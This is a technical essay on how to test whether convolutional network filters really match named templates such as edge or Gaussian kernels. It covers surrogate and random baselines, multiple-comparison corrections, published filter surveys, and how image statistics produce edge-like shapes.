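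Gavrikov and Keuper also built a random baseline for whole layers. They filled layers of different sizes with Gaussian noise, recorded the lowest entropies, and fitted a curve to them. They call a layer random if its entropy is above this curve. A layer below the curve has some structure, but its entropy doesn't show which template, if any, its filters resemble.

### Stricter surrogates

A *surrogate* is an artificial filter that keeps some properties of a learned filter and randomises the rest. The properties it keeps determine which explanations a test can rule out.

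The simplest surrogate is a copy of the filter with its weights shuffled. Shuffling keeps the exact values but destroys their smoothness, so most large filters can too easily match a template better than their shuffled copies do. For a filter with one dominant weight, the test is too strict. The 3×3 identity kernel has only nine distinct arrangements, including the original, so the estimated probability that it matches a central spot by chance can never fall below 1 in 9.

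An analyst can also score the filters of an untrained network with the same architecture. This often adds little to a comparison of weights because, as Trockman and colleagues note, networks typically start from independent random weights. It is more useful when the starting weights have structure or when the score depends on the network's responses to data.

Another method preserves the filter's spatial spectrum, which is the strength of each stripe spacing and orientation in the filter. The analyst takes the Fourier transform, keeps the strengths, randomises the positions of the stripes and transforms back. The resulting surrogates are as smooth as the original, but a compact blob in the original is spread over the whole grid. Almost any filter with its weight in the centre will therefore match a centred template better than its surrogates do, whether or not the filter is Gaussian. The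 method also treats opposite edges of the grid as neighbours.

A stricter option is to draw surrogates using a method from Trockman and colleagues. They computed the mean and covariance of all filters in a trained layer, then drew starting weights for other networks from a multivariate Gaussian with that mean and covariance. Filters drawn this way keep both the smoothness and the concentration at the centre. However, the covariance can already contain the pattern under test. If every filter in a layer were the same blob at a different strength, the surrogates would be that blob too, and the test would show nothing unusual. Matching a template more closely than these surrogates do is therefore strong evidence of a specific shape, though failing to do so is only weak evidence against one.

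Another control is to keep the filters fixed and randomise the templates. Because the formula is symmetric, 20 random 3×3 patterns will match about half of any set of filters at 0.7, trained or not. A human-designed bank should do clearly better than random banks of the same size. In a control of this kind, Babaiee and colleagues replaced their eight master key filters with eight random ones, and ConvNeXt V2's accuracy fell to about 0.1%. The comparison is stricter if the random patterns are as smooth and centred as the templates, because otherwise the templates may do better for those reasons alone.

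### The same problem in brain maps

Neuroscientists have developed such tests further. They often correlate two maps of the cortex, such as gene activity and tissue thickness. Nearby regions tend to have similar values, partly for biological reasons and partly because imaging software smooths the data. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* explains that this similarity reduces the true degrees of freedom and amplifies spurious associations. Smoothness in a filter has the same effects.

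BrainSMASH, a widely used program, creates surrogate maps in several steps, which *Testing for Network Specificity in Brain‐Behavior Associations Using Ordinal Dominance Curves* and *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* describe:

1. Measure how the difference between two locations grows with the distance between them. This curve is the map's variogram.
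2. Shuffle the values across locations, which destroys the spatial pattern.
3. Smooth the shuffled map, trying different amounts of smoothing.
4. Rescale it, and keep the amount of smoothing that brings its variogram closest to the original.
5. If the distribution of values matters, replace the surrogate's values with values from the original map.

The researcher generates many surrogates of one map and correlates each with the other map. The real correlation is surprising only if few of the surrogate correlations are as high.

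The "spin test" instead projects the cortex onto a sphere and rotates one map at random, which preserves the map's pattern but changes its location. *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* used 10,000 rotations. The software package *neuromaps* includes nine spatial null models and enables them by default, so users who correlate two maps get a suitable comparison.

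The shuffle-and-smooth procedure works fairly well for filters. A single 7×7 grid gives a noisy variogram, so it makes sense to estimate the curve from all the filters in a layer. But a variogram depends only on the distance between weights, so the surrogates' largest weights can be anywhere in the grid, while trained filters have theirs clustered in the middle. The spin test works badly for filters because a square grid has only four rotations, and a quarter turn changes a Sobel x kernel into a Sobel y kernel, which is usually in the template bank too.

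Brain research also uses a control like the random template bank. For each of 38 neuropeptide receptors, *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain* compared the receptor's gene with random genes that had matching spatial autocorrelation and distribution of values, and repeated the sampling 10,000 times. A filter study could choose its random templates the same way.

### Many filters, many tests

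In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis then found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this study and traces the error to a missing correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is needed because, when enough locations are tested, some will pass by chance.

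Filter matching involves two layers of multiple comparisons, since each filter faces many templates and each network has many filters. The first is simple to handle. The analyst runs the same search on every surrogate and records only the best score. With B surrogates, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the estimate

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of surrogates that score at least as high as the real filter}}{B+1}.$$

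Adding one to the top and bottom keeps the false-positive rate at or below its stated level for any number of surrogates, B. The smallest possible p is then 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 surrogates and 0.0099 for 100.

Testing many filters requires a separate correction. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 depthwise filters, so a test at the 5% level would pass about 331 of them even if all were noise. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 7.5 in a million. Reaching a p-value that small requires more than 132,000 surrogates per filter. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually less strict because it allows some false matches and limits their expected share among the filters that pass.

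With 20 templates, 6,624 filters and independent noise, the Bonferroni correction requires a correlation of about 0.99 for a 3×3 filter, but only about 0.65 for a 7×7 filter. Few trained 3×3 filters are likely to match an idealised template that closely, so naming individual 3×3 filters from their weights alone can seldom be justified. A claim about the share of a network's filters that match a template is easier to support, because it only requires a comparison with the share among surrogates.

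### Random networks as a baseline in interpretability

Researchers who study language models have run into the same problem with more elaborate methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on BERT, an older language model, after the researchers had replaced its weights with random numbers. Several of its internal signals correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. The researchers left out the correction on purpose, and note that they would not expect these weak correlations to survive it.

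Their other results are harder to attribute to luck. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, on the real BERT and on 100 random versions of it. For film reviews, probes on the trained model did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random models at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did better than those on the random models. Much of the information was already in the input and remained after passing through random layers.

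A third experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The researchers probed another language model, Pythia-160m, for the geographical coordinates of place names. They randomised the model's processing layers but kept its trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, random layers reduced that to about 38%, and the trained layers explained somewhat more than the random ones. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, they would have credited the later layers with information that the embeddings already contained. A similar problem arises for a filter in the middle of an image network, because the layers before it already shape its input.

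Sparse autoencoders are a closer parallel to template banks. They describe a language model's internal activity with a very large dictionary of directions, which researchers then try to name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to trained and randomly initialised models and found similar interpretability scores in many settings.

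In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model but froze the dictionary's 73,728 directions at random values. The single best direction for a concept such as sentiment predicted it with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as for the best direction in a trained dictionary. They attribute this to the number of directions, since among tens of thousands, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

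The random dictionaries did not match the trained ones in every comparison. In one, fully frozen directions explained 58% of the variance in the model's activity, against 85% for trained ones. The baseline that came close on nearly every measure let each direction move during training, as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Training could therefore determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length, so the baseline's success was not due to random directions alone. It does show that a dictionary can score highly on these measures with directions that stay close to random ones.

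### The thresholds in published filter surveys

In their 2024 survey, Babaiee and colleagues set a higher correlation threshold for 5×5 filters (0.8) than for 7×7 filters (0.7) because vectors in low-dimensional spaces tend to be closer in angle. More exactly, the average angle between random directions is 90 degrees in any number of dimensions, but the angles vary more in low dimensions, so close matches are more common by chance.

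The higher threshold for 5×5 filters reduces chance matches, but not enough to make the two sizes equivalent. Against independent noise, a 5×5 filter passes 0.8 about 70 times as often as a 7×7 filter passes 0.7. Matching the 7×7 rate would require thresholds of about 0.87 for 5×5 filters and 0.995 for 3×3 filters. Babaiee and colleagues dropped the method for 3×3 filters because their autoencoder fitted them poorly, and instead used k-means clustering to sort them into ten groups. Without a distance limit, k-means puts every filter into a group, so it would do the same with random filters.

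Even with 10,000 patterns in the bank, at most about 1 in 9,000 independent-noise filters would match one at 7×7, and at most 0.8% at 5×5. These limits come from adding up the chances of matching each pattern. The survey classified between half and 98% of the filters in each model, so independent noise cannot explain the result.

Smooth noise is a more serious alternative, and the survey's appendices contain no test with random or surrogate filters. The closest evidence comes from one ConvMixer network, in which the share of classified filters gradually grew over the first 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. This is good evidence that training produces the patterns, but it does not show how many smooth, centre-heavy filters with no more specific shape would also pass. The threshold may also reject filters that do have the patterns, since Babaiee and colleagues suspected that many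 of the rejected ConvMixer filters had the same patterns obscured by noise.

Since the template bank came from the filters under study, a fair test would have to rebuild it from surrogate filters. For each layer, an analyst could draw surrogates with the same covariance as the learned filters, train a new autoencoder on them and count how many pass the same threshold.

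## Surveys of trained filters and the names they were given

Large surveys have firmly established that networks trained by different people for different tasks contain many filters of the same few shapes. There is less evidence for the names those surveys give the shapes, and for some of the best-known shapes, another name fits the weights as well or better.

### Recurring shapes without names

The 2022 survey by Gavrikov and Keuper used no templates at all. Its 3×3 filters came from 21,436 layers, in models trained for 11 tasks on 71 datasets, with images ranging from natural scenes to medical scans and seismic data. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counted, and then computed principal components. This turns every filter into a mixture of the same nine patterns. Two groups of filters are alike if they contain similar amounts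 of each pattern, and the survey measures the difference between them as a *drift*:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i \hat a_i\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{sym}}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i)$$

Here P_i and Q_i are histograms of the amount of pattern i in each group, and â_i is the share of the variance that the pattern explains. KL_sym is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two histograms are identical.

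The nine patterns looked similar in most groups, although their order and shares of the variance changed. The main exceptions were GAN discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones. Otherwise, the task and the kind of image made little difference. Most of the drift came from layers that Gavrikov and Keuper call degenerate, whose filters were nearly all zero or nearly all copies of each other. Drift between copies of a small ResNet trained from different random weights was below 0.0006, but it reached almost 0.03 for MobileNetV2, another image network.

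This is good evidence that training leads to similar collections of 3×3 filters in very different settings. But it doesn't justify naming any single filter, because each filter is a mixture of all nine patterns, even though one of those patterns may look like an edge kernel.

### Depthwise filters, sorted by eye

The 2024 survey by Babaiee and colleagues assigned names to filter patterns. It covered more than a million 5×5 depthwise filters and more than a million 7×7 ones, leaving out each network's first layer, where Gabor-like filters were already well known. Babaiee and colleagues decoded 500 evenly spaced values of the autoencoder's one-number code into a long strip of patterns, then looked for stretches that looked similar and labelled them by hand.

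The filters were given ten labels, five for patterns with a positive centre and five for the same patterns with the signs reversed. "On-centre" and "off-centre" refer to a difference of Gaussians and its negative. Three more pairs refer to the first derivative of that function in each direction and to a second derivative. The last pair refers to a cross.

The share of filters that matched some pattern varied widely between networks. These figures are for 7×7 filters in models trained on the standard ImageNet collection of 1,000 classes:

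| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | Tiny, 97.3% | Huge, 82.1% |
| ConvNeXt | Tiny, 95.2% | Large, 91.3% |
| HorNet | Tiny, 80.7% | Large, 68.6% |
| MogaNet | Tiny, 80.8% | XLarge, 55.3% |
| ConvMixer | 20 layers, 58.0% | 32 layers, 56.7% |

Babaiee and colleagues concluded that more accurate models generally have more matching filters and suggested a link with the ability to generalise, but their figures only partly support this. ConvMixer is the least accurate network in their main comparison and has the fewest matches. But within every family in the table, the larger model has fewer matches. ConvNeXt V2 Huge, for example, has fewer than ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, although it classifies ImageNet more accurately (86.3% against 83.0%). More training data also had mixed effects. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised the share of matching filters to about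 98% for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny and 92% for Huge, but lowered it from 95% to 88% for the original ConvNeXt Tiny.

The mix of filter shapes changes with depth. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, on-centre and off-centre filters dominate the early layers. In deeper layers, these and first-derivative filters become rarer and crosses become more common, until nearly all the common patterns in the last layer are crosses.

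Crosses are awkward for the comparison with classical vision models, because they have no classical name. The nearest formula that Babaiee and colleagues found adds a horizontal ridge to a vertical one:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)+\exp\!\left(-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This function has a height of 2 at its centre and stays at about 1 along each arm to the edge of the grid. The learned crosses have a stronger centre than this, and Babaiee and colleagues do not specify their exact form.

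The boundary between blobs and crosses is also unclear. The 18 versions of ConvNeXt V2 in the survey fell into two groups with different proportions of blobs and crosses. When Babaiee and colleagues merged the on-centre blobs with the on-centre crosses, and the off-centre blobs with the off-centre crosses, the two groups looked alike, and the two merged classes were about equally common in every version. Perhaps some versions really do learn more crosses, but the labels may also divide a continuous range of shapes at an arbitrary point. The balance between on-centre and off-centre filters does not depend on where that point lies, so it is the more reliable finding.

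Some layers are exceptions. In HorNet Tiny, one layer has almost no matching filters, although the layers next to it look normal and the larger HorNet models have no such gap. Babaiee and colleagues do not know what causes it. Many networks with 5×5 filters have one or two layers full of solid squares in a corner of the grid instead of the centre. Babaiee and colleagues trained one of these networks, EfficientNet-B4, twice more from different random weights and saw a similar distribution of patterns across layers each time, so the squares are unlikely to be an accident of a single training run.

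### Standard convolutions and symmetry

Babaiee and colleagues also printed random samples of filters from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, three older families that use standard convolutions, and saw no structure in them. They compared these with the depthwise filters by eye, and the two groups differ in size as well as in type of convolution. The standard filters are mostly 3×3, while the depthwise samples include 7×7 grids, in which a shape is much easier to see.

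Averaged over many filters, standard convolutions favour smooth shapes, even though a single filter may look like noise. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, a master's thesis (Frija-Altarac, 2025), writes each 3×3 filter of VGG16 and ResNet50 as a weighted sum of the nine patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which run from a uniform grid to a fine checkerboard. The uniform grid and the two simplest gradients together held about 79% of the squared weights in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50. In random filters, three of the nine patterns would hold 33%.

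The thesis also measures how symmetry changes with depth. It averages a filter over its eight rotated and mirrored copies to get a symmetric part f_s, and calls everything else the antisymmetric part f_a. The share of the squared weights in the antisymmetric part is

$$\beta^2=\frac{\lVert f_a\rVert^2}{\lVert f_a\rVert^2+\lVert f_s\rVert^2}.$$

A Sobel kernel has β² = 1 and a Gaussian blur has β² = 0. "Antisymmetric" has a broader meaning here than usual. A line detector whose three rows are all −1, 2, −1 is its own mirror image, but its β² is 0.5 because a quarter turn changes it.

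Frija-Altarac found mostly antisymmetric filters in the early layers of both networks and mostly symmetric ones in the deeper layers. The thesis derives that β² for random 3×3 filters follows a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1.5. Under that distribution, 40% of random filters meet the thesis's threshold for "antisymmetric" (β² of at least 0.75), but only 3% meet the one for "symmetric" (at most 0.25). The result for the deeper layers is therefore more interesting, because a layer dominated by symmetric filters is very far from random, whereas one with many antisymmetric filters is not.

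Two features of the method limit what we can conclude from this. First, the counts include only the largest tenth of the channels in the largest tenth of the filters, or about 1% of all the 3×3 grids. Second, β² depends on the average weight, which the Pearson correlation ignores. Adding 2 to every weight of a Sobel kernel lowers its β² from 1 to 0.25, which is low enough to count as symmetric in the thesis. Some of the trend with depth could therefore come from a growing average weight rather than a change in pattern.

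That objection does not apply to the depthwise survey, which removes the average first. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, too, first derivatives are replaced in deeper layers by patterns that look much the same after a quarter turn. The two studies used different networks and measures, so their agreement makes it more likely that the loss of directional filters with depth is real, at least in these networks.

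### From thousands of filters to eight patterns

The survey's labels cover a continuous range of shapes. A year later, Babaiee and colleagues looked for a small set of fixed patterns that could stand in for all the filters of a network. They used a greedy search:

1. Decode 50 evenly spaced numbers into 50 candidate patterns.
2. Replace each of the 6,624 depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest rescaled and shifted candidate.
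3. Leave out each candidate in turn, measure the network's accuracy on ImageNet, and discard the candidate whose absence costs the least.
4. Repeat the previous step until no candidates remain, and record the accuracy along the way.

Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates were left, then fell sharply at around eight. Babaiee and colleagues took the ten best candidates, added four close variants of each, and searched again. This second search produced the eight master key filters. The network reached 76.7% accuracy with them, down from 83.0%. A search on the smaller ConvNeXt V2 Pico produced a similar set.

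The search selects patterns for their effect on accuracy, which is a better criterion than visual appeal, but it can only select from the candidates the autoencoder produces. Because the code is a single number, all the candidates lie along one curve through a 48-dimensional space of shapes, and the search could not select a useful pattern far from that curve. None of the eight is a clear cross, even though crosses dominate the last layer of the same network. Step 2 assigned the cross-shaped filters to whichever candidate was closest.

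Babaiee and colleagues then described Filters 1 to 4 as reminiscent of central differences, Filters 5 and 6 as first derivatives of a Gaussian, Filter 7 as a difference of Gaussians and Filter 8 as a very narrow Gaussian. They drew idealised versions of Filters 5 to 8 from formulas and judged the resemblance by eye.

### Fitting Gaussians to the eight

Lindeberg and colleagues replaced this visual comparison with explicit models. Their building block is a version of the Gaussian designed for grids:

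$$T(n;\sigma)=e^{-\sigma^2}I_n(\sigma^2)$$

The number n counts pixels from the centre, σ is the width, and I_n is a modified Bessel function. Multiplying a horizontal copy by a vertical one gives a two-dimensional blob, and simple operations on the blob give the other models:

- Filters 1 to 4 are differences between the blob and a copy of it one pixel away, such as T(n+1) − T(n).
- Filters 5 and 6 are centred differences, (T(n+1) − T(n−1))/2.
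- Filter 7 is a sharpening kernel, the identity minus a multiple of the blob's Laplacian.
- Filter 8 is the blob itself.

To find the widths, Lindeberg and colleagues tried several criteria. Two match how far the weights spread around the centre, using either the formula for a continuous Gaussian or one for the grid. The others minimise the sum of absolute or squared differences between the model and the learned pattern. When the horizontal and vertical widths could differ, the criteria gave these values of σ, in pixels:

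| Filter and direction | Spread, continuous | Spread, on the grid | Absolute differences | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, horizontal | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 1, vertical | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 4, vertical | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 5, horizontal | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| 8, horizontal | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Only Filter 8 has a fairly stable width across the fitting criteria. For Filter 1, the horizontal variance σ² is about three times as large under one criterion as under another. For Filter 4, the least-squares fit uses no vertical smoothing, so the fitted template has no real Gaussian shape in that direction. Lindeberg and colleagues attribute such disagreements to real differences between the models and the learned filters.

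Filter 5 shows where one such difference comes from. Its middle row is 0.20, 0.20, 0.54, −0.03, −0.53, −0.20, −0.22. The weights drop steeply in magnitude from one pixel off centre to two, then stay nearly level to the edge. A Gaussian derivative of any of the fitted widths falls by more than half from two pixels to three. No single width can match both the steep part and the flat part, so each criterion yields a different compromise.

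A Gaussian blob fits Filter 8 very well, but the blob is so narrow that many other shapes would fit too. With the widths from the grid-based spread criterion, the central pixel has about half of the blob's total weight and each of its four nearest neighbours has 9%. Calculated from the printed weights, the blob's correlation with Filter 8 is above 0.99, but so is that of a crude plus sign with 1 in the centre, 0.2 on each of the four neighbours and 0 elsewhere. The evidence supports describing the filter as "a small central bump". Calling it "Gaussian" also implies a theory of smoothing, which a bump this small can hardly confirm.

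### Rival names for the same weights

Filters 1 to 4 each have one dominant weight next to the central pixel and a smaller weight of the opposite sign at the centre. At least two names are plausible. Each filter is a shift kernel that copies a neighbouring pixel if the dominant weight is what matters, or a difference filter that detects edges if the contrast between the two weights matters.

The next table compares the two names, using correlations calculated from the weights that Babaiee and colleagues printed. Those weights have two decimals, so the correlations could be off by about 0.01. The "shift" template has a single 1 at the position of the dominant weight, and the "difference" template subtracts the central pixel from the neighbouring pixel at that position.

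| Filter | One-pixel shift | Two-pixel difference | Upper limit for any balanced difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The last column allows for smoothing. The off-centre differences in the models of Lindeberg and colleagues, smoothed with a Gaussian of any width, have equal and opposite weights on the two sides of a line half a pixel from the centre. Any filter is the sum of a part that changes sign when mirrored across that line and a part that stays the same. In Filter 1, the part that changes sign holds 72% of the squared weights, so no such difference can correlate with the filter at more than √0.72, or 0.85.

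The plain shift therefore fits Filter 1 better than any template in the family that Lindeberg and colleagues chose for it. The difference kernel clearly fits Filter 2 better than the shift does. The two kernels fit Filters 3 and 4 nearly equally well, and smoothing could make the difference kernel the better fit. Yet both papers give all four filters the same kind of name.

A measurement by Lindeberg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They calculated the average position of each filter's weights, ignoring signs. This average would be half a pixel from the centre for a balanced two-pixel difference and one pixel from it for a one-pixel shift. Filter 1's average is 0.60 pixels from the centre, or 0.75 when the outer weights count for less. It lies between the values for a difference and a shift, and which value it is closer to depends on the noisy outer weights.

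A third kind of template can score higher than both. The central row of Filter 4 contains 0.87, −0.35 and −0.30 side by side. A kernel with the weights 2, −1, −1 in those positions subtracts the average of the next two pixels from the first, and it correlates with Filter 4 at 0.98. It has no well-known name, so most template banks would not include it. Because it was chosen after looking at the weights, its high score is less impressive than the same score for a template fixed in advance.

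The name "derivative" suits Filters 5 and 6 because both subtract one side of the patch from the other, whatever the exact profile of their weights. The component that reverses sign when mirrored across the middle of the grid accounts for about 99% of the total squared weight in Filter 5 and 97% in Filter 6.

### The missing offset

Filter 7 has a central weight of 0.98 and small negative weights around it. Babaiee and colleagues call it a difference of Gaussians, and Lindeberg and colleagues call it a sharpening filter. It may also simply copy its input, since its correlation with the identity kernel is 0.99. However, the sharpening kernel that Lindeberg and colleagues fitted to this filter also has a correlation of more than 0.99 with the identity kernel, so the score cannot distinguish copying from sharpening.

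The sum of the weights would help to tell a copy from a contrast detector, but centring set it to zero in all eight patterns. Adding a small constant to all 49 weights of Filter 7 restores one possible sum or another:

| Constant added to each weight | Sum of the weights | Central weight after rescaling the sum to 1 | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot be rescaled | contrast detector |
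| 0.012 | 0.58 | 1.72 | sharpening |
| 0.020 | 0.98 | 1.02 | near-copy |

Lindeberg and colleagues chose the middle row, using the same compactness criterion as for the blob.

Filter 1 has the same problem. A pure one-pixel shift has a single weight of 1 and 48 zeros, which centring turns into 0.98 and −0.02. Most of Filter 1's outer weights are between −0.01 and −0.03. A reader who sees only the centred pattern cannot tell whether the network learned these small negative weights or centring produced them.

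The missing sums can still be computed from the original networks, and the 2024 survey reports their distribution for each label in ConvNeXt V2. The sums of first-derivative filters are centred on zero, as they should be for a derivative. On-centre and off-centre filters have mirror-image distributions, with higher sums for the on-centre ones, and the crosses have much larger sums. Babaiee and colleagues take these results as support for their labels. This is reasonable for the derivatives but less so for the on-centre filters, because an ideal difference of Gaussians also sums to zero.

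These doubts apply to most of the network's filters. Lindeberg and colleagues assigned each of the 6,624 depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to the closest of their eight models, and 77% went to either the blob (4,176) or the sharpening kernel (915). The fit allows either sign and any offset, so "Filter 8" is a family of kernels that share a pattern but can respond quite differently to uniform grey.

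### Regularity and use

The surveys show that a few centred, mostly smooth shapes account for a large share of the depthwise filters in several families of networks, and that retraining tends to produce similar collections. However, Babaiee and colleagues saw no clear patterns in a ConvMixer trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Where the regularity does appear, it needs an explanation, whatever the shapes are called.

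A count of shapes does not measure how much a network uses them. The depthwise survey scales every filter to the same length before comparing them, so a filter with tiny weights counts as much as one with large weights. In Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, about 10% of the layers consist mostly of filters whose weights are all close to zero. Frija-Altarac left out filters with small weights, but this only partly solves the problem, because the next layer can amplify a weak channel or multiply a strong one by zero, and neither effect can be seen in the filter's own weights.

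## Other causes of the same shapes: starting weights, architecture and image statistics

A filter can match an edge template far better than chance for reasons other than the network's task. The statistics of photographs might produce the shape whatever the network is trained to do, convolution might favour it, or the weights might have had it before training began. In all three cases the filter still subtracts one side of a patch from the other, so "edge detector" can be a fair description of its arithmetic. But the match would not show that the network needed an edge detector to classify pictures.

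### An edge pattern from symmetry alone

Take strips of three neighbouring pixels from random positions in a collection of images. Because the positions are random, all three pixels have the same variance a, both pairs of neighbours have the same covariance b, and the outer pair has some covariance c. Multiplying this covariance table by the pattern (1, 0, −1) gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c\\b&a&b\\c&b&a\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix}=(a-c)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

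The result is the same pattern multiplied by a number, which is the definition of a principal component. This holds for any values of a, b and c, so the central difference, the simplest edge kernel, is a principal component of photographs, X-rays and blurred noise.

The other two components have the form (1, s, 1). If the correlation between pixels is multiplied by 0.95 for each pixel of distance, they are (1, 1.02, 1), nearly a box blur, and (1, −1.97, 1), nearly a line detector. The blur accounts for about 96% of the variance, the edge for 3% and the line for 1%. On a 3×3 grid where rows and columns contribute separately to the correlation, each component is the product of a vertical and a horizontal pattern. The product of a vertical blur and a horizontal difference closely matches both the Prewitt and the Sobel x kernels, apart from sign.

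In larger patches, the principal components look like waves. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) shows them for 400,000 patches of 16×16 pixels from natural images, and shows similar waves for patches from a single hand-drawn picture of a tiger. It again attributes the waves to a covariance that depends only on the distance between pixels. The derivation is exact only for an infinitely long signal, and it is harder to determine how closely waves approximate the components of a small patch. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) shows that Fourier waves also closely approximate the components of physical systems whose statistics are the same at every position.

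The argument also applies to collections of filters. For three-weight filters, (1, 0, −1) is a principal component whenever the collection is statistically symmetric between left and right, even if the central weight varies more than the others. Suppose half the filters in a layer are (1, 1, 0) and the other half are (0, 1, 1). Every filter averages two neighbours, and none detects edges. Yet the filters differ from their mean only along (1, 0, −1), so the layer's single principal component is an edge kernel.

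Symmetry therefore makes it less surprising that the nine components in Gavrikov and Keuper's survey are similar across tasks, but symmetry alone does not determine how much of each pattern a network's filters contain.

Neuroscientists call the wave-like version of this problem "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components, which makes it hard to tell what the components mean or where they come from. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) reports that in phantom oscillations each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper studies a network trained on data about atomic nuclei, and argues that the network's components are real partly because they depart from this pattern by separating even and odd proton numbers. An analyst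 could check whether filter components also depart from the pattern.

### How patch statistics get into the filters

A principal component describes data, and it is not obvious why training should turn it into a filter. The best evidence that training does this comes from networks trained on photographs whose categories researchers assigned at random. These labels carry no information about the objects in the photographs, so the network can only memorise them.

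*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proves that with random labels and Gaussian inputs, the covariance of the first-layer filters has the same principal components as the covariance of the input patches. The proof relies on symmetry. Independent random starting weights have no preferred direction and the labels carry no information, so any preferred directions in the trained weights must come from the input data.

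They then tested the result on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are not Gaussian. They pooled the 5×5 first-layer filters of 70 networks trained on random labels, and the main components of the filters visibly resembled those of the image patches. The resemblance was obvious only in the pooled filters, not in individual ones. The alignment also appeared with real labels. Their intuition is that a tiny patch contains almost no information about what a picture shows, so real labels are nearly random at this scale too.

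Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, put numbers on the effect. They measured how strongly a layer's K filters w respond, taken together, to each principal component u of the patches:

$$e_i^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2$$

The list of values e is the layer's *energy profile*. Its correlation between networks shows how similar two first layers are as a whole. The main results are for VGG11, an image network with 3×3 filters:

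| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Real labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained on real labels and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Training clearly produces the profile, but most of it appears even when the training task is meaningless. Deep networks also don't need the profile for the task, since they did about as well when Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at random weights.

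They explain the profile with a simplified network that has one convolutional layer and no nonlinearity. A finite training set always contains small accidental correlations between patches and labels, and gradient descent fits them. If λ² is the variance of the patches along a component and η is the learning rate, then after t steps the filters' energy along that component is proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda^2)^t}{\lambda}.$$

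Early in training this is nearly proportional to λ, so the filters favour the blur-like components in which images vary most. After unlimited training it is proportional to 1/λ, which favours the finest patterns and removes the correlations between neighbouring outputs. Applying the formula to the three-pixel strip above, with a learning rate of 0.1, gives these relative energies:

| Training steps | Blur | Edge | Line |
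|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| No limit | 0.59 | 3.20 | 5.42 |

After 100 steps the edge pattern is the strongest of the three, although nothing in the calculation represents objects or their outlines. Real networks also seem to be partway through this process. In the photographs, colour values ten pixels apart correlated at more than 0.5. Random filters left this correlation almost unchanged, and learned filters reduced it to around 0.2.

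An energy profile does not determine what individual filters look like. A layer with one blob filter and one edge filter of equal length has the same profile as a layer with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The second layer contains two lopsided blobs, which would probably match different templates from the original blob and edge. The random-label results therefore explain why a layer as a whole favours certain patterns, but not why a particular filter matches a Gabor function.

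### Localised filters and sharp edges

Methods that use only the covariances between pairs of pixels tend to produce waves that fill the whole patch. Gabor functions, which are local, emerge from methods that use more than covariances.

*Sparse coding*, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996, looks for a set of patterns D from which every patch x can be rebuilt using only a few at a time:

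$$\min_{D,\alpha}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\lVert x_i-D\alpha_i\rVert^2+\lambda\,\psi(\alpha_i)$$

α lists how much of each pattern a patch uses, ψ penalises using many patterns, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On natural images, the learned patterns resemble Gabor functions. *Scene Statistics Part 2* (Schwartz, 2021) groups this method with independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. That method also produces filters like those of the visual cortex. Neither method uses labels or a classification task.

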